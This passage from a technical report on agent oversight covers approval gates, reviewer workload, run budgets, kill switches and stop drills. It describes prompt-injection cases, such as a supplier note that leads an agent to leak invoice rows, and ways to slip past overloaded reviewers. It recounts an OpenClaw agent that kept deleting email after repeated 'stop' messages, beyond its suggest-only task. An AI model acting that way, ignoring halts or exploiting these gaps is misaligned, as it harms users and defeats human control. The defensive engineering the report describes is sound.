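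This group blocked 39.6 percent of the overreaching actions. After adjustment, that was 20.1 percentage points less than the group that had to approve every action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points less than the group with the automated filter, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

Most of the rules did not decide anything. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 participants faced 245 overreaching actions between them:

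| Rule that applied | Overreaching actions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | Participants approved 133 and refused 66 |
| Never | 31 | All blocked |
| Allow | 15 | All went ahead |

When the assistant asked, participants approved 67 percent of these actions, compared with 40 percent in the group that approved everything individually. Selection could explain part of this gap, because the most cautious people may have chosen "never" and so received no prompt. It cannot explain the overall result, which also counts the actions they blocked. People who had just set a rule may have felt they had already dealt with the risk, but this is a guess, because the experiment did not collect their reasons.

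Participants had good reason to avoid firm rules in some categories. A rule against all spending would have stopped the airport ride they needed, and the "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. But every action involving private data was overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked nothing they needed, and 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask".

The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. Participants who set rules spent 129 seconds on permissions, including the time to set them, against 142 seconds for those who approved every action, but the difference was too uncertain to count as a saving. It is useful for a team writing a policy to separate rules that decide a case in advance, such as "never send money to a new recipient", from rules that still rely on whoever answers the prompt, such as "ask before sending money". Anthropic applies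 users' deny rules before the automated check runs, so those rules block a request even if the check would have approved it.

### Showing the reviewer the whole story

A request can look harmless even to a careful reader when the problem arose in earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send this file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains data the user wanted to keep private.

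The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool and arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
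| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The fourth screen showed the action's consequence directly above the buttons. In the invoice case, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. It did not indicate whether this was allowed, so the reviewer had to judge that from the user's instructions at the top.

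Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of moving from the full log to the combined effect is less certain: the adjusted estimate is a 7.9 percentage point reduction in unsafe approvals, with a 95 percent interval from a 19.7 point reduction to a 3.8 point increase. The better screens also led people to refuse slightly more safe requests. When the danger depended on several earlier steps, the last two screens did equally badly, with seven unsafe approvals out of 30 each.

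The researchers also used the monitor behind the fourth screen as an automatic gate. It records which files the agent derived from which data, and blocks any action that breaks the user's limits or has an incomplete history. In 120 runs with planted instructions, one agent carried out 6 unsafe actions with the gate, compared with 52 without it. The same agent completed 100 of 120 harmless runs, down from 104. When the record had gaps, the gate blocked much more legitimate work. Sending only those unclear cases to a person would give reviewers fewer requests, and each would state why it needs judgment.

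### How many requests one person can review

Better approval screens take longer to read, and reviewers have less time for each request as the number of requests grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares a gate that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second nominally provides more oversight, but its reviewer may be approving by habit by the time a dangerous action arrives.

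Turan simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until reaching a capacity *C*, then gets worse with each further request. The probability of catching a dangerous action at request number *n* is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, catches 50 percent of dangerous actions at the 50th, and catches 20 percent from the 65th onward. In a set of 125 actions, sending everything to this reviewer let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through. Sending 64 percent of the actions and running the rest automatically let 42 percent through. Some actions were run automatically by mistake, but the fresher reviewer caught enough additional dangerous ones to outweigh those mistakes.

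An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, a gate that escalated 88 percent of routine actions let the malicious one through 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless actions. A gate that escalated 26 percent of routine actions stopped it every time after the same number.

These results follow from the assumed curve, and Turan says they are not measurements of people. Two-thirds of the test actions needed approval or blocking, far more than in ordinary work. Anthropic's experiment supports the curve's downward slope but not its starting point, since its testers caught about 17 percent early on. Reducing the workload may therefore not be enough to make people reliable reviewers of shell commands.

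A team can still calculate whether its reviewers have enough time. Let *E* be the number of requests a day, *m* the average minutes a proper review takes, and *H* the minutes a day that one person can spend reviewing carefully. The number of reviewers needed is

*N* = *E* × *m* / *H*.

Suppose an approval gate sends 500 actions a day to human reviewers, each review takes two minutes, and a person can review carefully for three hours a day. The team then needs six reviewers (500 × 2 / 180 ≈ 5.6). With five requests a day, one person could review them all in ten minutes.

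The formula also gives the maximum number of requests the gate may escalate. One reviewer with the same three hours can handle 180 / 2 = 90 requests. If the agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, the gate can send that reviewer at most 0.9 percent of them. A team that sends all 500 requests to one reviewer leaves about 22 seconds for each. The volunteers who saw a full log or a combined effect typically took 33 to 39 seconds, so this reviewer would have to skip much of the evidence that made those screens effective.

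Requests also tend to arrive in bursts, so a reviewer who is busy all day will have a long queue. If requests arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard queueing formula puts the average wait before a review starts at

*m* × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where *u* is the share of the reviewer's time in use. With two-minute reviews, the wait is two minutes at 50 percent use and 18 minutes at 90 percent. During a long wait, the system may change enough that the agent's request no longer makes sense.

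When approval requests exceed the reviewers' limit, the team can make more actions reversible, remove permissions the agent doesn't need, or refuse whole categories of requests. An automated check can decide more of the remaining requests, so people review only those that are both unclear and serious. Asking reviewers to work faster would defeat the purpose of human approval.

The calculation doesn't show what share of dangerous requests reviewers catch, but a team can measure this by occasionally planting a dangerous request that the harness will never run, as in Anthropic's experiment. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted requests, the true rate is probably between about 71 and 87 percent. Planted requests have to be rare because reviewers who see them often will start looking for them, and the measured rate will then be higher than the rate for real ones.

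## Runaway loops and the budget for a single run

On July 29, 2026, a developer using Codex on Windows used up their subscription's entire allowance for one usage period and got nothing for it. In *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the developer reports 25,000 calls and 76 restarts in one session. The app kept going blank or restarting, and it made the computer almost unusable. Larger jobs had finished normally earlier that month. The developer suspects that Codex was stuck in a loop of restarting and compacting, which means shortening a long conversation so that the model can continue it.

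An approval gate is little help against this kind of failure, because each call can look harmless. The session needed a limit on the total number of calls, with a count that persisted across restarts. Codex made 25,000 calls over 76 restarts, or roughly 330 per restart, so a counter that reset each time might never have reached a limit of 1,000.

OpenAI had confirmed related faults a month earlier, after users saw their Codex allowances shrink while they were doing nothing. According to Huxiu's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026), OpenAI found that Codex was running automatic code reviews too often, splitting tasks into extra subtasks and repeatedly retrying work in the background. Some of the usage figures were also wrong. OpenAI reversed the changes responsible and reset everyone's allowance twice. These loops were in the software around the model, so a better prompt would not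 have stopped them.

### How the cost of a loop grows

Each turn sends the model the whole conversation so far, so later turns cost more than earlier ones. Suppose a run starts with 10,000 input tokens and each turn adds 2,000. The total input over *n* turns is

10,000*n* + 2,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

That comes to 2.95 million tokens for 50 turns and 41.8 million for 200, so four times as many turns use about fourteen times as many tokens. At an example price of $3 per million input tokens, the bill rises from $8.85 to $125.40.

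Caching lowers the bill because the provider charges less for text it has recently processed. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 50-turn run costs the same as 0.39 million uncached tokens, and the 200-turn run the same as 4.55 million. Both runs are far cheaper than they would be without caching, but the longer one still costs nearly twelve times as much as the shorter one. Compacting the conversation slows the growth in cost further, but a loop that never ends will still use up any budget.

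Agents that start other agents multiply the cost again, since each has its own conversation. Hemanth HM estimates in *Building Kill-Switches for Autonomous AI Agents* that a task that uses 30,000 tokens with one agent uses more than 150,000 once that agent starts four others. If subagents can also start agents, a three-level tree can have 13 agents running at once.

### What to limit

In May 2026, an agent ran up an Amazon Web Services (AWS) bill of $6,531.30 in about a day by renting oversized servers to scan DN42, a network run by hobbyists. Lan Tian (2026), a participant in the network, describes the incident in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, cautions that the story rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements. A token limit would not have helped the operator. Most of a run's cost can come from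 what the agent buys, so a money limit has to include paid tools as well as model calls.

Servers are awkward to budget for because they keep costing money after the run ends. When the agent requests a server, the harness can charge the run for the server's maximum lifetime and set the server to shut down when that time is up.

A budget for an agent that handles refunds could combine five limits. The amounts here are only examples.

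| Limit | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3 million | Servers, paid searches and other purchases |
| Money spent on the run | $4 | Harm that costs almost nothing to cause, such as deleting a record |
| Time | 20 minutes, excluding waits for approval | A fast loop that does its damage within the time allowed |
| Tool calls | 40 | Large differences in cost between calls |
| Changes | 3 refunds, totaling at most $200 | Wasted searches and model calls |

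The limit on changes should apply to the run's total as well as to each action. If the harness checks only that no refund exceeds $60, an agent in a loop can issue a hundred refunds of $50. The limit on the total works only if the software that executes each action checks it first, which Knight Capital's software did not do with its $2 million limit.

### Checking a call before making it

A harness that adds up costs after each call will always discover an overspend too late. Before each call, it should work out the most that the call could cost and compare this with what remains. For a model call, the condition is

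amount spent + input tokens × input price + maximum output tokens × output price ≤ budget.

Suppose a run has a $2 budget and has spent $1.85. The next call has 40,000 input tokens at $3 per million, which cost 12 cents, and may produce up to 8,000 output tokens at $15 per million, which could cost another 12 cents. The total of 24 cents exceeds the 15 cents left. The harness can refuse the call or cap the output at 2,000 tokens so that it fits.

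*Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?* (Bartak, 2026) reports tests from September 2026 that ran without such a check. The test protocol described the one-cent ceiling as a reservation, but the records showed that it stopped the runs only after their estimated costs had reached 47.8 and 40.0 cents. An overshoot of less than 50 cents hardly matters for model calls under a $50 budget. But if a harness checked a refund limit only after issuing each refund, the refund that broke the limit would already have reached the customer.

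### One counter for parallel agents

Microsoft found a different fault while testing TokenOps, its open-source system for budgeting single runs. One agent searched the web and a second summarized the findings, and they shared a $2 budget. Each agent ran in its own process and counted only its own spending, starting from zero, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. The developers fixed this by moving the count into a ledger that both agents read and update.

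Agents working at the same time can still overspend a shared budget. Suppose two agents check the budget, both find 30 cents left, and each starts a call that could cost up to 25 cents. The run may then exceed its budget by up to 20 cents. To prevent this, the ledger has to deduct the maximum cost before a call starts, process one deduction at a time, and return any unused amount afterward. If the ledger is stored outside the agents' processes, it can also survive restarts like those in the Codex session.

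By default, TokenOps reads a local copy of the count and updates the shared ledger after each call. This is faster than checking the ledger over the network before each call, but the local copy can be out of date. That is reasonable for cheap model calls, but for refunds or orders, the harness should wait for the count from the shared ledger.

### Detecting a loop early

A budget stops a loop eventually, but a loop detector can often stop it sooner. Hemingway (2026) gives a small example in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, one practitioner's experiment with simulated costs and code written with AI help. The test agent calls a mock tool to "summarise market data" five times a second, and its completion check always fails. Hemingway tries several ways of stopping it, including a cap of 50 steps, a spending ceiling and a detector for repeated patterns.

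CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Budget Caps* (2026) suggests a simple detector that keeps a list of recent calls and blocks any call that has appeared too often with the same arguments. The table shows when each of three limits would stop Hemingway's loop. The step cap is from the experiment, while the other settings and the price of 5 cents per call are illustrative.

| Limit | Setting | Calls made | Time before stopping |
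|---|---|---|---|
| Identical calls | 3 among the last 10 | 3 | 0.6 seconds |
| Spending | $1 | 20 | 4 seconds |
| Steps | 50 | 50 | 10 seconds |

The detector is quickest here because the simulated agent never changes its request. A real agent might reword its search each time. The detector would then find no identical calls, and the spending limit would stop the run after 20 calls. The detector could also stop an agent that is working properly, such as one that checks the status of a software build every minute. A single tool call that waits for the build to finish avoids this problem.

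TokenOps checks for repeated actions that produce the same result. It first adds a correction to the conversation, then halts the run if the repetition continues. Ordinary code makes these decisions, rather than the model being limited.

Microsoft reports that, across 27 trials, TokenOps reduced the average cost per run from 6.8 cents without controls to 1.4 cents, and raised the number of runs that succeeded within the spending cap from 18 to 26. The results show that the controls can contain runs like these, but not that the answers were as good. Microsoft also hasn't yet measured how often the system halts a run that should have continued.

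*Benchmarking a kill switch for runaway AI agents* compares a looping agent with and without a dollar limit, and notes that the percentage saved is of little use for predicting savings on other workloads. An endless loop costs more the longer the tester leaves it running, so the tester can make the saving almost as large as they like. The dollar limit is more informative because it is the most that one run can lose.

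### Setting the limit from successful runs

Engineers can't set a sensible budget from one trial run, because token use varies a lot between runs of the same task. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had agents based on eight models attempt 500 software problems four times each. On average, the most expensive run on a problem used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as many. *TokenCast* (2026) also found that token use varied widely with a newer model, GPT-5.4, across 8 or 16 repeats of 48 tasks.

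Task difficulty is a poor predictor of cost. In Bai and colleagues' data, 6.7 percent of the problems that experts thought would take a person under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The models' own forecasts of their token use were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39.

A team can instead collect successful runs from one task slice and set the budget near the top of their range. If future runs resemble past ones, the chance that the next successful run will cost more than all *n* earlier successes is

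1/(*n* + 1).

A budget set at the highest cost among four successful runs would cut off about one valid run in five. With 99 successful runs, it would cut off about one in 100. The team should use a generous limit while collecting this data, since a tight one would keep expensive successes out of the record.

Failed runs should be left out of the budget calculation, because including them would raise the limit that is meant to stop such runs. Bai and colleagues compared 100 problems that every model failed with 230 that every model solved. The models generally used more tokens on the failures, with a difference of under half a million for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about two million for Kimi-K2. The researchers suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognize a hopeless task and stop.

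Changing the model also calls for new measurements. On the same problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. A budget based on GPT-5 could therefore stop many valid runs after a switch to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would look like a fall in quality.

### Why a monthly cap is not enough

Many teams rely on account-wide spending limits, some of which only send a warning. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) explains that OpenAI's spend alerts do not stop requests. A separate hard limit makes requests fail once tracked spending reaches it. Anthropic lets customers set a monthly cap for the organization and limits for its workspaces, and rejects requests once usage reaches a limit.

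A hard monthly cap can take effect while a run is still going, so Microsoft overstates the problem when it argues that a monthly cap acts only after the run that overspent has finished. The more serious problem is that the cap does not distinguish between runs. If a company has a $10,000 monthly cap and a typical run costs 50 cents, one loop can waste thousands of dollars before the cap takes effect, and the cap then stops every other agent on the account as well.

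Cloud billing is even slower. Kelly notes AWS Budgets updates at most three times a day. Wiggers, in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, puts the delay between spending and billing at roughly a day, about as long as the DN42 agent took to run up its whole bill.

An account cap is still worth having because a budget in the harness can't count calls made outside it. Wiggers describes a three-person agency that received a $14,000 AWS bill in one day after attackers stole its access keys and used them to run Claude.

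Many runs can also together exceed a company's budget, even if none of them goes wrong. According to Fortune (2026), Uber used up its 2026 AI coding budget within four months. Forrester's *Your AI Bill Is A Context Problem* points out that Uber had ranked its teams by how much they used the tools. A tighter budget for each run would not have removed the teams' incentive to use the tools more.

Most overruns are much smaller. The research firm IDC (2026) surveyed organizations across the Middle East, Türkiye and Africa and found that 61 percent exceeded their 2025 budget for AI in the cloud, but 83 percent of the overruns were under 15 percent. IDC credits early governance for keeping overruns small, though these figures alone cannot establish the cause. For a company with overruns of that size, a run budget is useful mainly as protection against a rare but very expensive loop.

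### When a valid task reaches the limit

Caps will sometimes stop work that was going well. *Your AI Agent Has No ROI. That's Why You Want a Kill Switch* argues that a company would never cap an advertising campaign that reliably returned $1.50 for every dollar. The same reasoning applies to an agent if the company knows that further spending will pay off, but it usually doesn't know this during a run. The average return on past runs is little help once a run has become unusually expensive.

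Research on token use gives only partial support for stopping expensive runs. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four attempts at each problem by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then leveled off. The more expensive attempts also viewed and edited the same files more often. These results are a good reason not to give every run more tokens. But because accuracy leveled off, many of the most expensive attempts still succeeded, and a strict cap would have stopped some of them before they finished.

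When a run reaches its budget limit, a better response is to pause it with its progress saved, so that a person can grant an extension and the agent can continue from the same point. The request for an extension should include what the agent has finished, what it has spent, what remains and how much more it needs. If one in ten of these runs would succeed with another $4, each additional success would cost about $40, which may be worthwhile for a difficult software repair but not for a question about a parcel.

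Extensions also take up reviewers' time. If 1 percent of 2,000 daily runs reach the limit and each extension request takes two minutes to review, the team spends 40 minutes a day on reviews. If 20 percent reach it, reviews take more than 13 hours a day, and the team should recheck the budget or the agent.

Other tasks should end differently when the budget runs out. A waiting customer should be transferred to a member of staff, along with a summary of what the agent has already checked. A research agent can return what it has found and mark the answer as incomplete. At about 80 percent of the budget, TokenOps switches to a cheaper model and instructs the agent to answer from what it has. The harness should also reserve a little of the budget for a closing message, since an abrupt stop can leave the user with only an error.

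The pause has to hold even if part of the system fails. *Your Agent Needs an Allowance* describes a service that keeps its usage counters in a fast temporary store and its pause flag in a durable database. If the temporary store fails, an agent that is already paused stays paused. Other customers can keep working, so a billing outage doesn't interrupt them, but their spending isn't counted until it ends. An agent that issues refunds should instead stop when its counter is unavailable, because the system can't check whether the next refund is within the limit.

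Each extension must also be for a fixed amount and approved by someone other than the agent. Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing company Maxio, gave one of his agents a prepaid token balance that automatically charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) recounts that the agent used up $1,000 over a weekend and the balance refilled while Jenkins was out to dinner.

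## An inbox agent that ignored "stop": what a kill switch has to do

A budget stops an agent once it has used a set amount, but a person who sees an agent doing damage needs to stop it sooner. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, watched from her phone as an agent deleted her email. She sent several messages telling it to stop, but it kept going until she got to the computer it was running on.

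### What happened to the inbox

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions through a chat app. It had worked well for weeks on what she called her "toy inbox". She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Yue explains in posts that Willison (2026) quotes that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which shortened the conversation and dropped her instruction.

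Yue's screenshot shows the agent running one command after another. A comment in one command describes a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". She then ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the host.

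Nearly all of this account comes from Yue. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* reports that the outlet could not independently verify what happened to the inbox. According to CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, nobody has published the session logs, a full transcript or an analysis by OpenClaw's developers. Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. If the commands moved the emails to Gmail's trash, as their wording suggests, Yue would normally have had 30 days to restore them.

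The screenshot is fairly good evidence that the typed messages did not work, but weaker evidence of why the deletions began. TechCrunch suggests that the agent may have fallen back on its instructions for the toy inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had also tried to remove every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's files, and told a commenter that she might have missed one. To determine the cause, an engineer would need to see the shortened conversation that the model received.

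If the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, weeks of good results there could not show how the agent would behave after compaction. Whatever the cause, the agent did not need permission to delete email, because its task was only to read and suggest. With read-only access to the mailbox, it could not have deleted anything even if it lost the instruction.

### Why a typed "stop" is only more input

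When a user types a message to an agent, the harness normally adds it to the conversation, and the model reads it on its next turn. If a command is still running, that turn may be minutes away. Some harnesses hold new messages until the run ends.

Even after the model reads the message, nothing forces it to stop. It usually will, but the rest of the conversation may be full of steps toward deleting the emails. Some commands also keep running without the model. A comment in Yue's screenshot refers to looping until everything old is gone. If that was a loop inside a shell command, it would have kept deleting emails even if the model had read her message and issued no more commands.

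A harness can instead look for a stop command before it passes a message to the model, and cancel the run itself. CoClaw reports that OpenClaw's documentation describes such commands, including "stop" and "that's enough". Yue's messages may not have matched them. If a harness recognizes "stop" only when it is the whole message, it will treat "Stop don't do anything" as ordinary conversation. After the incident, people on X suggested the exact wording she should have used, but few users would remember it in an emergency. A stop button that sends its own signal to the harness is more reliable, but it won't work if the harness has frozen or the command has moved to another machine.

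### Four controls outside the model

A kill switch usually combines several controls, because each one leaves something running.

| Control | What it stops | What it can leave running | If staff cannot reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the process | The agent's loop and, if the harness tracks them, the commands it started | Subagents on other machines, queued jobs, and requests that another server has already accepted | Shut down the machine through the cloud provider's console or by hand |
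| Close the tool gateway, the service that passes tool calls on to other systems | New calls from every agent and subagent that uses the gateway | The model, which keeps costing money; calls already in progress; commands that bypass the gateway | The gateway refuses calls once its own permission to operate expires |
| Revoke credentials | New requests that use those credentials, from any machine | Open sessions, tokens that remain valid until they expire, and any other credentials the agent can find | Short-lived credentials expire without anyone's help |
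| Switch traffic back to the old process | New work for the agent | Every run that has already started | The system that assigns requests sends them to the old process by default |

Yue canceled the process, which is often enough for one agent on one computer. On a server, a program that restarts crashed software may start the agent again, so the harness needs to save the stop order outside the process and check it before starting. Disconnecting the user's app isn't a substitute, because a session can continue afterward, according to OpenClaw's documentation as cited by CoClaw.

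A tool gateway can disable all the tools that change data and leave the read-only ones available, so staff can still use the agent to find out what it did. This only works if the agent has no other way to change data, such as the direct request that the PocketOS agent sent to Railway.

Revoking credentials covers such routes, provided the team knows which credentials the agent has. It may not work immediately, because many services check that a token is genuine and unexpired but not whether it has been revoked. A one-hour token may therefore keep working for most of an hour. A database may also keep a session open after an administrator changes the password. The team should give each agent its own credentials, because staff will hesitate to revoke a token that the payment system also uses.

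Switching traffic back protects new customers but not those whose refunds are already in progress. It also requires the old process to have enough capacity. If an agent handles 2,000 conversations a day and the remaining staff can handle 500, the team has to decide in advance which customers will wait.

In most cases, staff should first disable the tools that change data, since doing so is quick and easy to reverse. They can then cancel the runs and subagents, empty the job queues, revoke the credentials and send new traffic to the old process. Finally, they should check the affected systems directly, because the agent's log may end when the agent shuts down, while a mail server or bank continues to carry out requests it has already accepted.

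### When the switch itself fails

Hemingway tests a switch built as a flag that the agent's program checks before each action and that the agent cannot change. He recommends that the switch "fail closed", meaning that the agent stops if it cannot read the flag, but his sample code treats a missing flag as permission to continue. The code also stores the flag in an environment variable, which a program receives when it starts. Changing the variable from outside does not affect a program already running, so nobody could use this version to stop a loop in progress. For production, he recommends a shared store. Such faults are easy to miss because the agent works normally until someone needs the switch.

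A safer design gives the harness permission to run for a short time, such as 30 seconds, which it must keep renewing. If staff withdraw the permission, or the service that grants it fails, the agent can't start new actions after 30 seconds. A shorter period stops agents sooner but puts more load on the service and lets a brief network fault interrupt good runs. With 1,000 agents, renewing every 30 seconds sends the service about 33 requests a second, compared with 1,000 a second if each agent acts once a second and checks before every action.

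OpenAI has built a central stop for its research systems that also refuses permission by default. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every research job that uses a model, including training, evaluation and data processing. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of any job that should be stopped. The next time that job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. If Control Room fails, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from research jobs until the service returns. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, but the company's public services use separate controls.

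In its November 2026 statement *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI said its system can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). 凤凰网 explains that the delay comes from a cache, a temporary copy of recent permissions, and that OpenAI aims to make the stop immediate. The 35-second limit applies only to the model's output, so a command the agent has already started may continue for longer. A team with a similar system would still need to cancel commands and close tools.

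Staff also need a route to the switch that does not depend on the system they are trying to stop. OpenAI's engineers lost access to their controls in an ordinary outage on December 11, 2024, which lasted more than four hours. New monitoring software overloaded the control plane, the part of the system that engineers use to manage the servers, and they could not get into it to remove the software. Yue's second route was to run to her Mac mini. For an agent in the cloud, it could be a separate login to the cloud provider's console, on a different network from the agent.

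### How many actions happen before the halt

If an agent takes *r* actions a second, the number of actions between the first harmful one and the halt is about

*N* = *r* × (*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>stop</sub>).

Suppose an agent acts once a second, an alert appears after 60 seconds, someone takes 120 seconds to decide, and the stop takes 35 seconds to take effect. The agent completes 1 × (60 + 120 + 35) = 215 actions before it halts. Ten agents with the same fault would complete 2,150. One action can affect many records, such as a command that trashes a whole inbox, so the team should count the emails or refunds affected as well as the calls.

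In this example, an instant stop would prevent only 35 of the 215 actions, while halving the decision time would prevent 60. Neither would help against a single nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS, so a kill switch is useful only for harm that repeats or continues.

The same formula also gives a speed limit. If a company can tolerate ten wrong refunds and needs 215 seconds to stop the agent, the harness should allow at most one refund every 21.5 seconds, while still enforcing the run's limit on total refunds.

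OpenAI's 35 seconds are measured only from the decision to intervene. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a research agent within minutes, but staff didn't end the run until hours later, 吴 (2026) reports in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*.

One way to shorten the decision is to pause the agent first and investigate afterward. Suppose a needless pause costs $200 in delayed work, each harmful action costs $5, and an investigation takes 120 seconds. If the alarm is real, waiting for the result costs 120 × $5 = $600. Pausing immediately is cheaper on average when the probability *p* that the alarm is real satisfies

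600*p* > 200(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 25 percent. The person on duty therefore doesn't need to be sure, and should be able to pause an agent without waiting for a manager. For alerts that are usually right, the software can pause the agent itself. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

Pausing is easier to justify when it affects only part of the service. If the only switch turns off every agent in the company, staff will wait for more evidence before using it. Separate switches for a run, a tool, a release and the whole system let them act on a suspicion without interrupting unrelated work.

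### What EU law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make human oversight possible. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the organization using it, or do both.

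These rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

Many agents will fall outside the requirement. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. An agent that tidies its owner's inbox or tracks a bank card would not normally count as high-risk, even though it can delete data or place orders.

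The phrase "safe state" matters because an immediate halt can cause harm. An agent at an X-ray facility might stop after opening a shutter, leaving a sample in the beam. An agent that handles orders might stop after charging a customer but before placing the order. For each tool, the team should decide what must happen after a halt, and ordinary code should carry it out without calling the model. At the X-ray facility, that code would close the shutter. For the interrupted order, it could add the charge to a list so that staff can place the order or refund the customer.

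Article 14 sets no time limit for the halt and does not mention drills. In a guide for companies, Standard Intelligence interprets the article as requiring a documented and tested emergency procedure. This goes further than the article's wording, but the advice is sensible, because a company can hardly know whether its staff could interrupt a system if they have never tried.

### Rehearsing a stop

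A stop drill should test the people as well as the software. The team can build a harmless test agent that writes a numbered row to a spare table every second. It should also start a subagent, put a job in a queue and run one long command, because these are what a simple stop often misses. The drill could then go as follows:

1. Someone outside the on-call team makes the test agent start writing rows it should not write, and notes the time. The on-call person does not know when this will happen.
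2. The on-call person has to notice the alert, find the right switch and use it with their normal equipment. At least one drill should take place at night, when that may be a phone.
3. The team records the time of the first wrong row, the alert, the decision, the stop order and the last row. If the order came at row 180 and the last row is 221, the stop took about 41 seconds.
4. An hour later, someone checks the table again for late rows from the queue or the subagent, and looks for processes, servers and credentials that are still active.
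5. The team restarts the test agent and blocks its connection to the switch. The agent should stop by itself within the planned time.
6. Staff use the second route to stop another test run, without the main control system.
7. A named person approves the restart, and the team checks that no canceled job starts again by itself.

The test agent should use the same harness, gateway and kind of credentials as the real one. Otherwise the drill may only show that staff can stop the test agent. The team also needs to try switching a small share of real traffic back to the old process, since a simulation won't show whether staff can handle the extra work.

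A planning figure should be based on more than one drill, because the time people take to notice a problem and decide to stop the agent varies widely. As with run budgets, the next drill after ten similar ones has a one in 11 chance of being the slowest yet. Stopping the agent in a real incident will probably take even longer, because staff in a drill don't have to worry about customers or lost revenue. The slowest drill is therefore a better starting point for the formula above than the average.

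The team should repeat the drill whenever it adds a tool, changes how the agent logs in or lets the agent start subagents, since each change can give the agent a way to act that the existing kill switch doesn't block. New on-call staff should run the drill before their first shift.

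## Anthropic's Research system: saving progress and resuming without repeating an action

An agent may have done hours of work before a crash, a budget limit or a kill switch stops its run. Starting again wastes that work, but resuming carelessly can repeat an action, such as paying a refund. When Anthropic built Research, its search feature with a lead agent and subagents, it dealt mainly with wasted work.

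### How Research keeps a long run going

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, reports that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Restarting after an error is therefore expensive, and it frustrates users. Anthropic built Research to resume from where the error occurred. The harness saves regular checkpoints and retries failed calls. It also notifies the model when a tool is failing, and the model can often find another way. The lead agent saves its plan separately at the start, because the system truncates conversations longer than 200,000 tokens and could cut the plan.

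To find faults, Anthropic traces each run and also monitors patterns in the agents' decisions and interactions, without monitoring the contents of users' conversations.

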